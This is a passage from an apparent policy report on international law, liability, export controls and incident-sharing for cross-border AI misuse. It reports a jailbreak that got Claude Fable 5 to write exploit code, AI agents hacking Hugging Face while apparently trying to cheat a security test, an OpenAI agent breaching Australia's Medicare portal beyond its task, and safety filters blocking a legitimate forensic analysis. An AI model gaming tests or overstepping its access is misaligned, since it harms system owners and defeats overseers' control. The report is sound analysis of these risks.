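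Such warnings show that misuse is foreseeable, but they don't identify an attack that the developer state could stop. Ireland takes a middle view, in which a state must take preventive steps if it knows of an identifiable risk that people within its jurisdiction intend to cause serious harm abroad. That would cover a known gang, but probably not a company that doesn't intend its model to be misused. Okwori (2026), in *The Obligation Within the Obligation*, goes further, arguing that due diligence includes a duty to monitor for harm across borders. But Austria, Norway and several other supporters of due diligence explicitly reject a general duty to monitor.

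*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) offers a way around the uncertainty by arguing that the precautionary principle and the right to life already require states to regulate AI. Under the precautionary principle, uncertainty is no excuse for failing to prevent serious or irreversible harm. The paper is about the risk of human extinction, so its argument applies better to a model that might help someone make a deadly virus than to one that helps with ransomware. The argument's legal basis is also disputed, because lawyers still debate the exact content of the precautionary principle and how far human rights treaties protect people outside a state's territory.

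Causation is hard to prove because a criminal's decision comes between the model's release and the attack, and the criminal might have managed with another model. The Toolkit treats a similar break in the causal chain as a major obstacle. The victim's side can cite the climate opinion, in which the ICJ still required a clear and direct causal link but said that courts could apply this requirement flexibly, case by case. The court also said that a victim can hold one state responsible even if others are responsible too. But every tonne of carbon dioxide adds to global warming, whereas most downloads of a model harm nobody. A victim would probably have to show that the operator used this model and that it made a real difference, which is difficult when investigators can't identify the model.

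Before a release, a developer state could take reasonable steps such as requiring companies to test models for dangerous abilities, filter their training data or warn software makers about flaws that a model has found. Several states say that the duty to take such steps depends on a country's capacity, which makes it more demanding for the rich, technically advanced countries where most leading models are built. In its defence, the developer state could say that experts disagree about what works. Moonshot's filtering of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, for example, had little effect. The state could also cite the benefits of open release to people in other countries.

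Timing is the hardest problem for the victim. The developer state can prevent harm before an open-weight model is released, but it learns of an attack only afterwards, when nobody can recall the model. A duty triggered by knowledge of a particular wrongful act therefore comes too late to prevent most misuse of these models. A duty to regulate hazardous activities in advance would come in time, but few states have accepted one for software.

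Publishing a model is probably not a breach by the developer state under current law, although it might be if the state ignored strong evidence of an exceptional danger. The law applies much more clearly to hosted models. If a gang attacks a foreign hospital through a model running in an American data centre, it is using computers on American territory. Once the hospital's government has notified Washington, even the 2021 American statement implies that Washington should take reasonable steps. Due diligence also fits the state from which the attackers operate. Austria gives the example of a government that knows a ransomware gang is working from its territory, receives a complaint from the victim and refuses to investigate.

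Existing law therefore gives the developer state the least responsibility for open-weight models, which are also the hardest to control after release. Even where a breach is clear, no court can automatically hear the case. Denmark and Switzerland say that an injured state may take countermeasures, which are normally unlawful steps meant to make the other state comply, but a small country may not want to take them against the United States or China.

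### What cybercrime treaties can add

Cybercrime treaties are aimed at the operator, so they can help even when no state is responsible. The Budapest Convention, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001, has about 80 parties, including the United States but not China or Russia. Its parties must make hacking a crime, preserve computer data at one another's request and keep a contact point open around the clock. The UN General Assembly adopted a broader convention against cybercrime in December 2024. More than 60 countries, including China and Russia but not the United States, signed it in Hanoi in October 2025. It takes effect once 40 states have ratified it.

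These treaties are most useful when the operator used a hosted model. A French prosecutor could ask the American authorities to preserve a provider's records before someone deletes them, then ask for the account details and prompts. If the operator ran a downloaded copy, the provider has no such records, though the prosecutor could still ask for data from a company that rented out the server.

Both conventions also cover the supply of criminal tools. The Budapest Convention makes it a crime to distribute a program designed or adapted primarily for hacking offences if the supplier intends it to be used to commit them. This could cover a model retrained to attack networks and sold to criminals. It would not cover Kimi or Claude, which have many legitimate uses and whose developers don't intend them to be used for these crimes.

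Cooperation is least likely in the cases that worry governments most. A state that ordered an attack won't help prosecute the people who carried it out, and both treaties let states refuse requests that would harm their security or other essential interests. Neither China nor Russia extradites its own citizens. The treaties could help far more against ordinary criminals, whom most governments have some reason to catch.

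Countries can also extend their own criminal law. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that Britain increasingly holds companies criminally liable for failing to prevent offences such as fraud and bribery, even abroad, and predicts that Britain will apply these laws to AI. But the fraud and bribery laws mainly cover crimes by people who act for the company, such as employees and agents. Parliament would have to widen them considerably to cover a stranger who downloads a model.

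### Making developers pay

Civil liability could give developers a reason to prevent harm without anyone having to prove that a state broke the law. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds that important gaps remain, especially in the liability of model developers. When harm crosses a border, the victim also has to work out which country's courts can hear the case, which law applies and whether anyone will enforce the judgment.

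Suing a foreign government is harder still, because states are usually immune from each other's courts. Some countries make an exception for injuries within their own territory. Völkerrechtsblog's *Rethinking the Territorial Tort Exception in the Age of Proxy States* points out that there is little case law on applying this exception to cyberattacks. In 2022, however, the English High Court let a Saudi dissident sue Saudi Arabia over spyware on his phones.

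*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* looks to other industries for better approaches. One is strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm its product causes even if it was not careless. International agreements on nuclear power combine strict liability with a rule that channels claims to the plant's operator, so victims don't have to sue every supplier. Another approach is a shared fund, like those that compensate people injured by vaccines.

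Strict liability would address the incentive problem in premise 3 most directly, because a developer that had to pay for harm abroad could no longer ignore it. But victims would still have to prove which model the attacker used. It might also make developers pay for crimes they could not reasonably have prevented, and some would stop publishing useful models. A rule limited to developers that skipped agreed safeguards would be fairer, but governments would first have to agree on the safeguards.

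A shared fund could pay victims without anyone having to identify the model involved, but it weakens developers' incentive to be careful. If ten developers paid equal shares, a careless one would bear only a tenth of the cost of the harm it caused. The fund could charge more to developers with weaker safeguards, as insurers do with risky customers, but someone would have to inspect those safeguards. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* also questions whether taxpayers should cover the risks of a private technology and doubts that rival powers racing to develop AI would accept binding liability rules.

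A country can act alone to impose liability on companies that have offices or customers there. It has much less power over a foreign developer that gives its model away and has no assets within reach of the country's courts. Holding such a developer liable depends on the cooperation of its home government. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, call for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Lopez Conte (2026), in *Open-source AI and its implications for international security*, warns that policy has not kept pace with the spread of open-source AI to malicious groups.

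## Whether a country can protect itself alone

Victims' governments can't rely on existing law to make a developer state answer for most misuse. Premise 4, that no country can close the gap alone, would still be false if they could manage without the developer state's help. To protect itself alone, a developer state could try to keep its most dangerous models away from foreigners, and any state could try to strengthen its defences until other countries' models matter much less. The United States tried the first approach in June 2026 and reversed itself after 18 days.

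### The directive of 12 June

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards, and anyone could use it. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of vetted partners for defensive security work.

Late that Friday afternoon, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from both models, in the United States or abroad, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it shut down both models for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the department's letter gave no details of the security concern.

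The concern was a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had persuaded Fable 5 to point out several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive passed this on to officials, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company repeated the test, weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit code. One of those models was Kimi K2.7, an earlier model from Moonshot in Beijing. Anthropic had an obvious interest in downplaying the jailbreak, although it named the models it used and reviewed the report with Amazon and the government.

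On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* reports that the list covered around 100 organisations. Fable 5 remained unavailable. The same day, OpenAI said it would at first release its new GPT-5.6 only to partners approved by the government, which had asked it to delay a wider release (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). On 30 June, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Anthropic models, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

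### Whether access over the internet is an export

The department's order was an export control, which requires a government licence before a good, a technology or access to it goes to foreigners. It came as an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the letter's two legal grounds. The first is a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation covering exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The department had never before used these grounds to require a licence for every foreigner worldwide.

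It is unclear whether anything was exported. The model's weights stay in the United States, and only text crosses the border. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department advised companies that using cloud software from abroad is not an export, as long as nobody transfers the underlying technology or source code. The cloud industry has relied on that advice since. Congress is considering a Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department regulate remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that lawmakers think the department lacks this power today.

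The department's best reply is the idea of a deemed export. Under American rules, sharing controlled technical knowledge with a foreigner counts as an export even when both people are in the United States. If a model's answers are like an engineer's advice, giving a foreigner access to the model could count too. Reddie points out that Lutnick's letter of 26 June mentions deemed exports. But the rules define controlled technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some item, and the department did not say which item it meant.

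A company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. The department then lifted the controls without settling the question, so other AI companies still don't know whether they need a licence to serve foreign customers.

Export law is harder to apply to open-weight models than to hosted models, which are already the easiest to control. An earlier American rule on exporting model weights, which the government no longer enforces, exempted published weights because nobody can contain them.

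### What the directive achieved

For 18 days, foreign attackers could not use Fable 5. They could still use GPT-5.5, older Claude models and Kimi, and if Anthropic's tests are right, those models could also do what had alarmed the government. Mythos 5 was already limited to vetted partners. Cutting off foreigners probably prevented very little harm, unless someone had a more serious jailbreak that never became known.

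The pressure on Anthropic did more good. The company trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, and it promised the government earlier access to new models and faster warnings about jailbreaks. The filter protects people everywhere, because Anthropic sells Fable 5 around the world. The filter also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

Allied defenders suffered much of the harm from the cutoff. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The organisations that regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June were all American. The cutoff affected even the NSA, which had been using the latest version. Chatham House also objects that cutting off foreign safety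 institutes leaves governments with less evidence about what the models can do, just when they might have to handle a crisis together.

Some of these problems came from haste. With a few months' notice, Anthropic could have set up identity checks and kept serving Americans and close allies. Anthropic itself says governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process. But even a well-planned American control would cover only American models, and it would not stop attackers who are American or can pass as American. Distillation is another way around it, as the US agencies' accusations about Kimi K3 and Fable 5 suggest.

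Such controls can help only for as long as the American lead lasts. Even if the United States had denied all foreigners access to Mythos 5, they could have downloaded a model with comparable hacking skill about five months later, when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Vetted access and blacklists

Five months is still useful if defenders have the model in the meantime. Project Glasswing is based on this idea. Through it, Anthropic has released its Mythos models to selected organisations since 7 April 2026. These partners look for flaws in their own products and in open-source software, which anyone can use and inspect, and try to get them fixed before attackers have a similar model. They found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The programme then took in about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. In October,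 Anthropic merged it with another access programme and created three tiers of access (Todd, 2026, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*).

Vetting users makes more sense than sorting them by nationality, because a British hospital network is a safer user of Mythos than an American criminal. But a private company decides who qualifies, and in June the company's government overruled it in an afternoon.

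American officials have also threatened to act against the Chinese companies they accuse of distillation. In July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". American firms need a licence to supply controlled goods to foreign organisations on the Entity List. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, thought some listings were almost certain, but on 24 July they were still a threat. The US agencies' September advisory on distillation did not add anyone to the list.

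A listing would make it harder for Moonshot to buy American chips and software, which might slow down its next model, but anybody could still download the current one. An American ban on using Chinese models would work no better, because attackers would ignore it.

China may restrict its own models. Uren cites reports from July that Beijing was considering export limits on Chinese AI, including new open-weight models. Until then, the government had presented AI as a public good for all humanity, and publishing models had helped Chinese companies win users abroad. Uren doubts that Beijing will remain comfortable letting everyone have powerful models whose safeguards are easy to remove. But Moonshot still published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, so any limits China has adopted did not stop one of its strongest models from leaving the country.

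If Washington controlled access to American models and Beijing stopped publishing the most dangerous Chinese ones, each for its own reasons, much of the gap would close without any agreement. This possibility seriously challenges premise 4. But each government would have to accept lost sales and influence without knowing whether the other would do the same, and either could change its mind within a week, as the United States did in June. So separate national controls might start without an agreement, but they would be more likely to last with one.

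### Defending against any model

The second strategy doesn't depend on what developers do. On 22 June 2026, the heads of six cybersecurity agencies in Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, which together form the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, warned that AI would transform both attack and defence within months. Their message, the *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), which the NSA published, asks the leaders of organisations to do five things:

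1. Disconnect systems that don't need to be on the internet.
2. Install security updates faster.
3. Replace or isolate old systems that no longer get updates.
4. Limit who can get into critical systems, and check their identity properly.
5. Practise responding to a break-in, on the assumption that one will happen.

The agencies concede that none of this is new. They also urge defenders to use AI, because attackers already do. At the time, the American directive still barred Australians, Britons, Canadians and New Zealanders from two of the best models for the job.

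Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, who study AI's effects on society, make a more general case for defence in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and conclude that society needs protection beyond well-behaved models and attempts to stop models from spreading. They call resilience, roughly the ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence against AI risks and say it must become central. They want it as part of a broad set of measures, so they are not arguing against safeguards or international agreements.

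Resilience has a big practical advantage over controls and treaties, because no rival has to consent to it or keep a promise. A hospital with good backups can recover from ransomware whether the attackers used Claude, DeepSeek or no AI at all. But Kapoor and colleagues also argue that people and organisations change more slowly than AI improves, which is a problem for resilience, their own remedy. A gang can switch to a new model in a day, while a health service may need years to replace its old computers.

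### How fast defenders can fix flaws

AI has made it much easier to find software flaws. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that models found fewer than 20% of the flaws in one academic test at the start of 2025 and more than 85% in 2026. Somebody then has to check each finding and report it to the people who maintain the software, who have to write and release a fix. Every user then has to install it.

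Anthropic keeps a public record of possible flaws its models have found in open-source software. As of 2 November 2026, the count was 37,966 (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports, many of them without an outside check, and had released fixes for 629.

VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains why this count is lower than Anthropic's 629. Anthropic includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never answered the report, while VulnCheck counted only entries with the status "fixed".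 Anthropic's number is therefore the better measure of how many flaws maintainers have fixed, but it is still only about an eighth of those reported.

The Cloud Security Alliance gives the same figures for an earlier date, so it is possible to estimate the pace.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws with a released fix | 97 | 629 |
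| Share fixed | 6% | 12% |

Anthropic sent maintainers about 650 reports a month over this period, and they fixed about 100. At that rate, they would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if no new reports arrived.

This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because some reports don't need a fix. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, assessed 25 reports from Anthropic in the autumn. He rejected 19 and rated the other six as minor, though he still had to read them all. According to KIberblick, curl now handles reports of low and medium severity in public, because it was receiving an "avalanche" of them.

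Other flaws are duplicates of ones somebody else has already reported. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts more than 1,650 duplicates in the ledger, nearly all added since September. If other defenders can find the same flaws independently, attackers with a similar model presumably can too, so a flaw left unfixed for months is a risk.

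Big software makers fix flaws much faster. Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in a speech on 3 November that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month and that large companies were fixing hundreds in a single update (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Glasswing partners such as Microsoft and Cisco also fix flaws in their own products without listing them in Anthropic's ledger. The backlog is therefore most informative about smaller open-source projects, which often depend on a few volunteers. Companies and governments everywhere use these projects' code, and no country can fix all of it by improving its own security.

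### Good practice and its limits

VulnCheck found that attackers have so far exploited only two of the 442 published flaws it credits Anthropic with finding. It treats this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. Another explanation is that attackers rarely need new flaws, because so many organisations leave old ones unfixed.

The NCSC's evidence fits the second explanation. In its November warning about AI-assisted attacks, the agency said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). AI gives organisations that neglect basic security less room for error. CyberScoop reported that the agency believes good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen.

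This is the best evidence against premise 4. If it holds up, a government could prevent most of the current harm without China's or America's agreement, by getting its hospitals, companies and ministries to do what security experts have recommended for years.

However, the agency can judge only the attacks it has seen, and attackers who get past good defences are harder to notice. People can also know the right practice and still not follow it everywhere. WannaCry, for example, hit computers that had not been patched.

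The agency's own advice became more urgent a week later. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), posted on 1 December, followed the news that two AI models had completed the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network. The testers had not planted a flaw in that network for the models to find, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The agency now tells organisations to install updates within hours and to put less of their equipment on the internet. A bank with a large security team can probably do this, but a rural clinic probably can't, and neither can an organisation whose software has no update yet.

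### Countries without the best tools

Defenders can't work at this speed without AI, and few countries control the best models. In June, Chatham House warned that most of the world's governments and central banks could come to depend on American companies for their cybersecurity. Outside the United States, Britain's AI Security Institute got early access to Mythos, and the EU was offered access after talks. OpenAI opened its own restricted security model to the European Commission and to defenders whose identity it had checked. At the June G7 summit, governments discussed a scheme for sharing the best models with "trusted partners", which would still leave out most countries.

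Countries outside such schemes get some of the benefit, since users in Kenya receive the same browser updates as users in California. But nobody in California is likely to check the software that a Kenyan ministry commissioned for tax or health records. To check it, the ministry needs a capable model of its own, or one that a foreign company and its government won't suddenly switch off. Middle powers could pool their expertise and plan for crises together, but this would not give them a leading model.

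Open-weight models are one way a country can protect itself. Their defensive value became clear in July 2026, when a group of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the company that runs the main website for sharing AI models. The agents entered through a rigged dataset, collected passwords and spread across several of the company's systems over a weekend. OpenAI (2026) later acknowledged that its models were responsible and had done it during an evaluation. According to Uren, they were looking for a way to cheat on a security test. The break-in was therefore an accident rather than misuse, but Hugging Face had to respond as it would to any attack.

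Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company first sent the attack records to leading hosted models for analysis. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because the records were full of real attack commands and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own computers, so none of the stolen passwords in the records had to leave the company. The model analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events and worked out what the intruder had done in hours instead of days.

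*The AI Attack Was American But the Defense Was Chinese* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that American companies had over-engineered their safeguards and that a Chinese model had in effect thwarted an American one. Hugging Face's account doesn't support all of this. The company's own AI-assisted monitoring detected the break-in, and its engineers closed the holes and replaced the passwords. It used the Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to investigate the attack. Hugging Face also wrote that the episode "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advises defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves and to have it ready before an attack.

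That advice is sensible, even though it comes from a company whose business depends on shared models. Vetted access to a hosted model with fewer safeguards would have solved the problem of the blocked requests, but the records would have gone to an outside company. The June directive had also just shown that a government can end such access overnight, whereas a downloaded model keeps working whatever its developer or any government decides.

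Attackers have the same advantage. Nobody has measured whether open-weight models help defenders more than they help attackers, and the answer probably varies by country. A state needs skilled security teams to get much benefit from GLM-5.2, but it faces the attacks with or without them.

### What remains of premise 4

Taken literally, premise 4 is true. The United States can delay foreigners' access to the best American models, and recently that has gained it about five months. Neither the United States nor China can recall the other's models. A country with good defences will suffer much less harm, but it still depends on maintainers abroad to fix the software it uses, and often on foreign companies for the AI it defends itself with.

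Critics are right, however, that national measures could do a great deal. For hacking, most countries would probably prevent more harm next year by paying for updates, backups and trained staff than by negotiating over model safeguards. These measures would help against attackers whether or not they use AI, and would still be useful if an agreement failed.

Biological misuse is harder to respond to than a cyberattack because a new vaccine takes months to develop and produce, while a software company can send out a fix overnight. A single country can stockpile protective equipment and watch for outbreaks, but it can't rely on this to contain a pathogen that somebody made with help from a foreign model, so its safety would still depend on the least careful country developing these models.

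The premise that a country can't protect itself alone is therefore strongest for biology and for countries that can't afford good defences or get the best tools. It is weakest for rich countries facing ordinary hackers. Even those countries would benefit if other governments told them, before a new model's release, what it could do, because patching takes time and their own controls don't apply abroad.

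## Warnings, incident reports and shared testing between governments

Even if no country can fully protect itself alone, an agreement is only useful if rivals would keep its terms. Premise 5 is that states can find such terms. The easiest involve sharing information, because a government can pass on a warning without giving up a model, a weapon or a market.

Incident notification means telling the people affected by a harmful event that it has happened, ideally by a deadline. In threat sharing, organisations exchange what they know about attackers, such as their network addresses, malware and methods. In joint evaluation, testing bodies from different countries test the same model together, or at least use a common method so they can compare results.

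Hunt.io found the Chinese operators who used both Claude Code and DeepSeek only because the operators had left their servers unprotected. Threat sharing might have exposed them sooner. If Anthropic or DeepSeek had spotted them and passed on their network addresses, the other company could have searched its customer records. That would have worked only if the operators were using DeepSeek's hosted service rather than a downloaded copy of the model.

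Joint evaluation might have prevented the 18-day cutoff of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic showed only afterwards that weaker models could find the flaws that had alarmed the US Commerce Department. If American and allied institutes had already compared those models, officials might have known this before they cut off access for all foreigners.

### The Medicare breach

Before dawn on 19 June 2026, an AI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent had first tried and failed to get unpublished data from another Australian health agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament to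 reconstruct what happened after the break-in.

*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the agent took both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patient records or passwords. This was an accident, but Australia was in the same position as a state targeted by misuse, because a company abroad held most of the evidence.

It took three months for the news to reach the prime minister's office.

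| Delay | Dates in 2026 | Length | What might have shortened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before OpenAI recorded the breach | 19 June to 12 August | up to 54 days | Closer monitoring of its agents |
| Before OpenAI told Australia | 12 August to 10 September | at least 29 days | A legal deadline |
| Before the prime minister's office heard | 10 to 19 September | 9 days | A staffed contact point |

OpenAI discovered the breach while reviewing billions of past test and training runs. It then reported a "security vulnerability" to an email address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public. Nobody there noticed the message for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September, but senior officials elsewhere in the government didn't hear about it for another four days.

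A strict reporting deadline would therefore have removed about a third of the delay. A deadline can't make a company report something it hasn't noticed, and a prompt warning does little good if nobody reads it.

An earlier warning would have been useful, though. According to OpenAI's email, the agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. Services Australia could have fixed the flaw in June if it had known. The flaw was still there in September, so anyone else who found it in those months could have used it too.

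The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department, found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also faulted the government, whose procedures worked well for malicious attacks but were not designed for an incident like this one. Officials were unsure how new the problem was, so they were slow to consider what it meant beyond one website.

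In November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. It plans a regulator that could fine AI companies for failing to notify it "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government will also consider making it a crime to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by an AI model.

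Australia can do much of this without a treaty because OpenAI wants Australian customers, which supports the critics of premise 4. But a fine is a weak threat to a developer with no business in Australia, so Australia depends on that developer's home government to pass on a warning. The review recommends encouraging AI companies to set up research in Australia to give the government more leverage.

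### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The United States and China are the most important governments for such warnings, and they have talked about AI at three summits in 2026. At the first, in Beijing in May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would set up a protocol of best practices to keep criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models. Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, reported Bessent as saying that China was interested in talking because the United States was ahead in AI. Bessent also said the United States would build in its own practices and values and then "roll those out to the world".

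The Chinese account was broader and vaguer. On 19 May a foreign ministry spokesperson said the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments, and that the countries should work together to promote AI's development and improve its governance. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) does not mention a protocol or non-state actors. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu found that in their accounts of the summit as a whole, both sides claimed "stability" but meant different things by it, and called the result "a mutually useful ambiguity".

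Four months later, the two governments had still signed nothing on AI guardrails, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. Just before President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, American officials proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) report in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI.

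On 25 September, the White House published a fact sheet announcing a regular dialogue with China and a channel for incidents. The dialogue is meant "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", or "super intelligence", the term President Donald Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". The next exchange is due by November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

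The White House text is more specific than the Chinese statement of May because it includes the channel, but it is also narrower. The Chinese ministry spoke of improving how AI is governed, while the Americans promised only to exchange views. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, soon made that limit explicit, warning that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

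In a speech on 10 November, published by the Treasury, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a wire report on the speech, notes that Trump was reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

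The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, days after Washington tightened its restrictions on technology exports to China. According to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026), the Chinese readout included a pledge of more cooperation on AI. Thorbecke (2026) reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement after the talks mentioned this agreement.

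| Subject | Where it comes from | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue | Chinese statement (May) and White House fact sheet (September) | Who attends and what they must produce |
| Incident channel | White House fact sheet and Bessent's published speech | What counts as an incident, what notice each side owes, who staffs it |
| Exchange of testing methods | Bessent's published speech, as something he expected | Which tests, and in how much detail |
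| Keeping models from non-state actors | Bessent's interview in May | What the protocol would require |
| Joint guardrails | Trump's remarks in November | What they are |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent's account in November | The wording, and which decisions it covers |

After three summits, the two governments' firmest results are an agreement to keep talking and a promise to set up a channel. That is more than they had in 2024, but too little to show whether either would keep a promise that required it to give something up.

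### Making an incident channel work

The idea of a channel predates these summits. In 2024 Lawfare published a proposal that included two scenarios. In one, a drone swarm malfunctions in the South China Sea, and the US military might want to assure its Chinese counterpart that the drones' behavior is unintended. In the other, a model from a third country tries to get into critical infrastructure, leaving Washington and Beijing only minutes to work together.

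The US and Chinese governments already have a leaders' hotline and a defence telephone link. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of provisional recommendations, argues that these lines are too slow for AI incidents, connect the wrong experts, lack agreed procedures and might fail in a crisis. One of its examples is a criminal group that steals a model's weights and spreads them around the world. In that case, the officials who answer the phone would need to know what the model can do and how to warn the companies most at risk.

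It isn't clear that such people would be on the line. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai, citing Reuters, wrote after the May summit that trade negotiators were the main coordinators of the AI talks. They thought this made practical sense because those teams meet often and know each other. But trade negotiators may be tempted to use AI safety as a bargaining chip, and the Fudan scholars expected the dialogue to lean towards trade issues such as export controls.

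The threshold for using the channel matters just as much. Under the American proposal, an incident would have to threaten national security. The Medicare breach probably would not have qualified, since the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called its direct effects minor. It might not even meet the definition in the World Internet Conference report, which requires consequences such as injury, property loss, infringement of rights or disruption of critical infrastructure. But if companies had to report everything unusual an agent did, officials would receive more reports than they could handle. It would be sensible to reserve the telephone for emergencies and include near misses in a regular written exchange.

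How quickly a hotline can deliver a warning also depends on how quickly companies discover and report incidents. OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover what its agent had done in Australia. If the same agent had broken into a Chinese hospital, the White House could not have warned Beijing until OpenAI had discovered the break-in and told American officials. Each government would therefore need reporting rules for its own developers before it could promise the other a prompt warning.

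Warnings between governments also depend on officials answering each other's calls. After the US military shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, according to the Pentagon. Kelly and colleagues argue in their title that the United States and China "need a habit of talking" before the first AI crisis. Routine contact about minor incidents is one way to build that habit, and it would show each side early whether the other replies.

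### Safety institutes, UN bodies and plans to share threat data

Several wider bodies already exchange information about AI, but none can force a company or government to share it. In 2024 ten members set up a network of national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States, but not China. The network's scientists compare methods and run joint tests. Chatham House says that the United States belongs "on paper" and that the network was not designed for political action.

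The institutes also depend on developers for access. In an executive order signed in early June 2026, Trump asked American companies to let government agencies test their models for 30 days before release, but compliance is voluntary. An institute can download a Chinese open-weight model without permission, but only after its release, when it is too late to hold it back.

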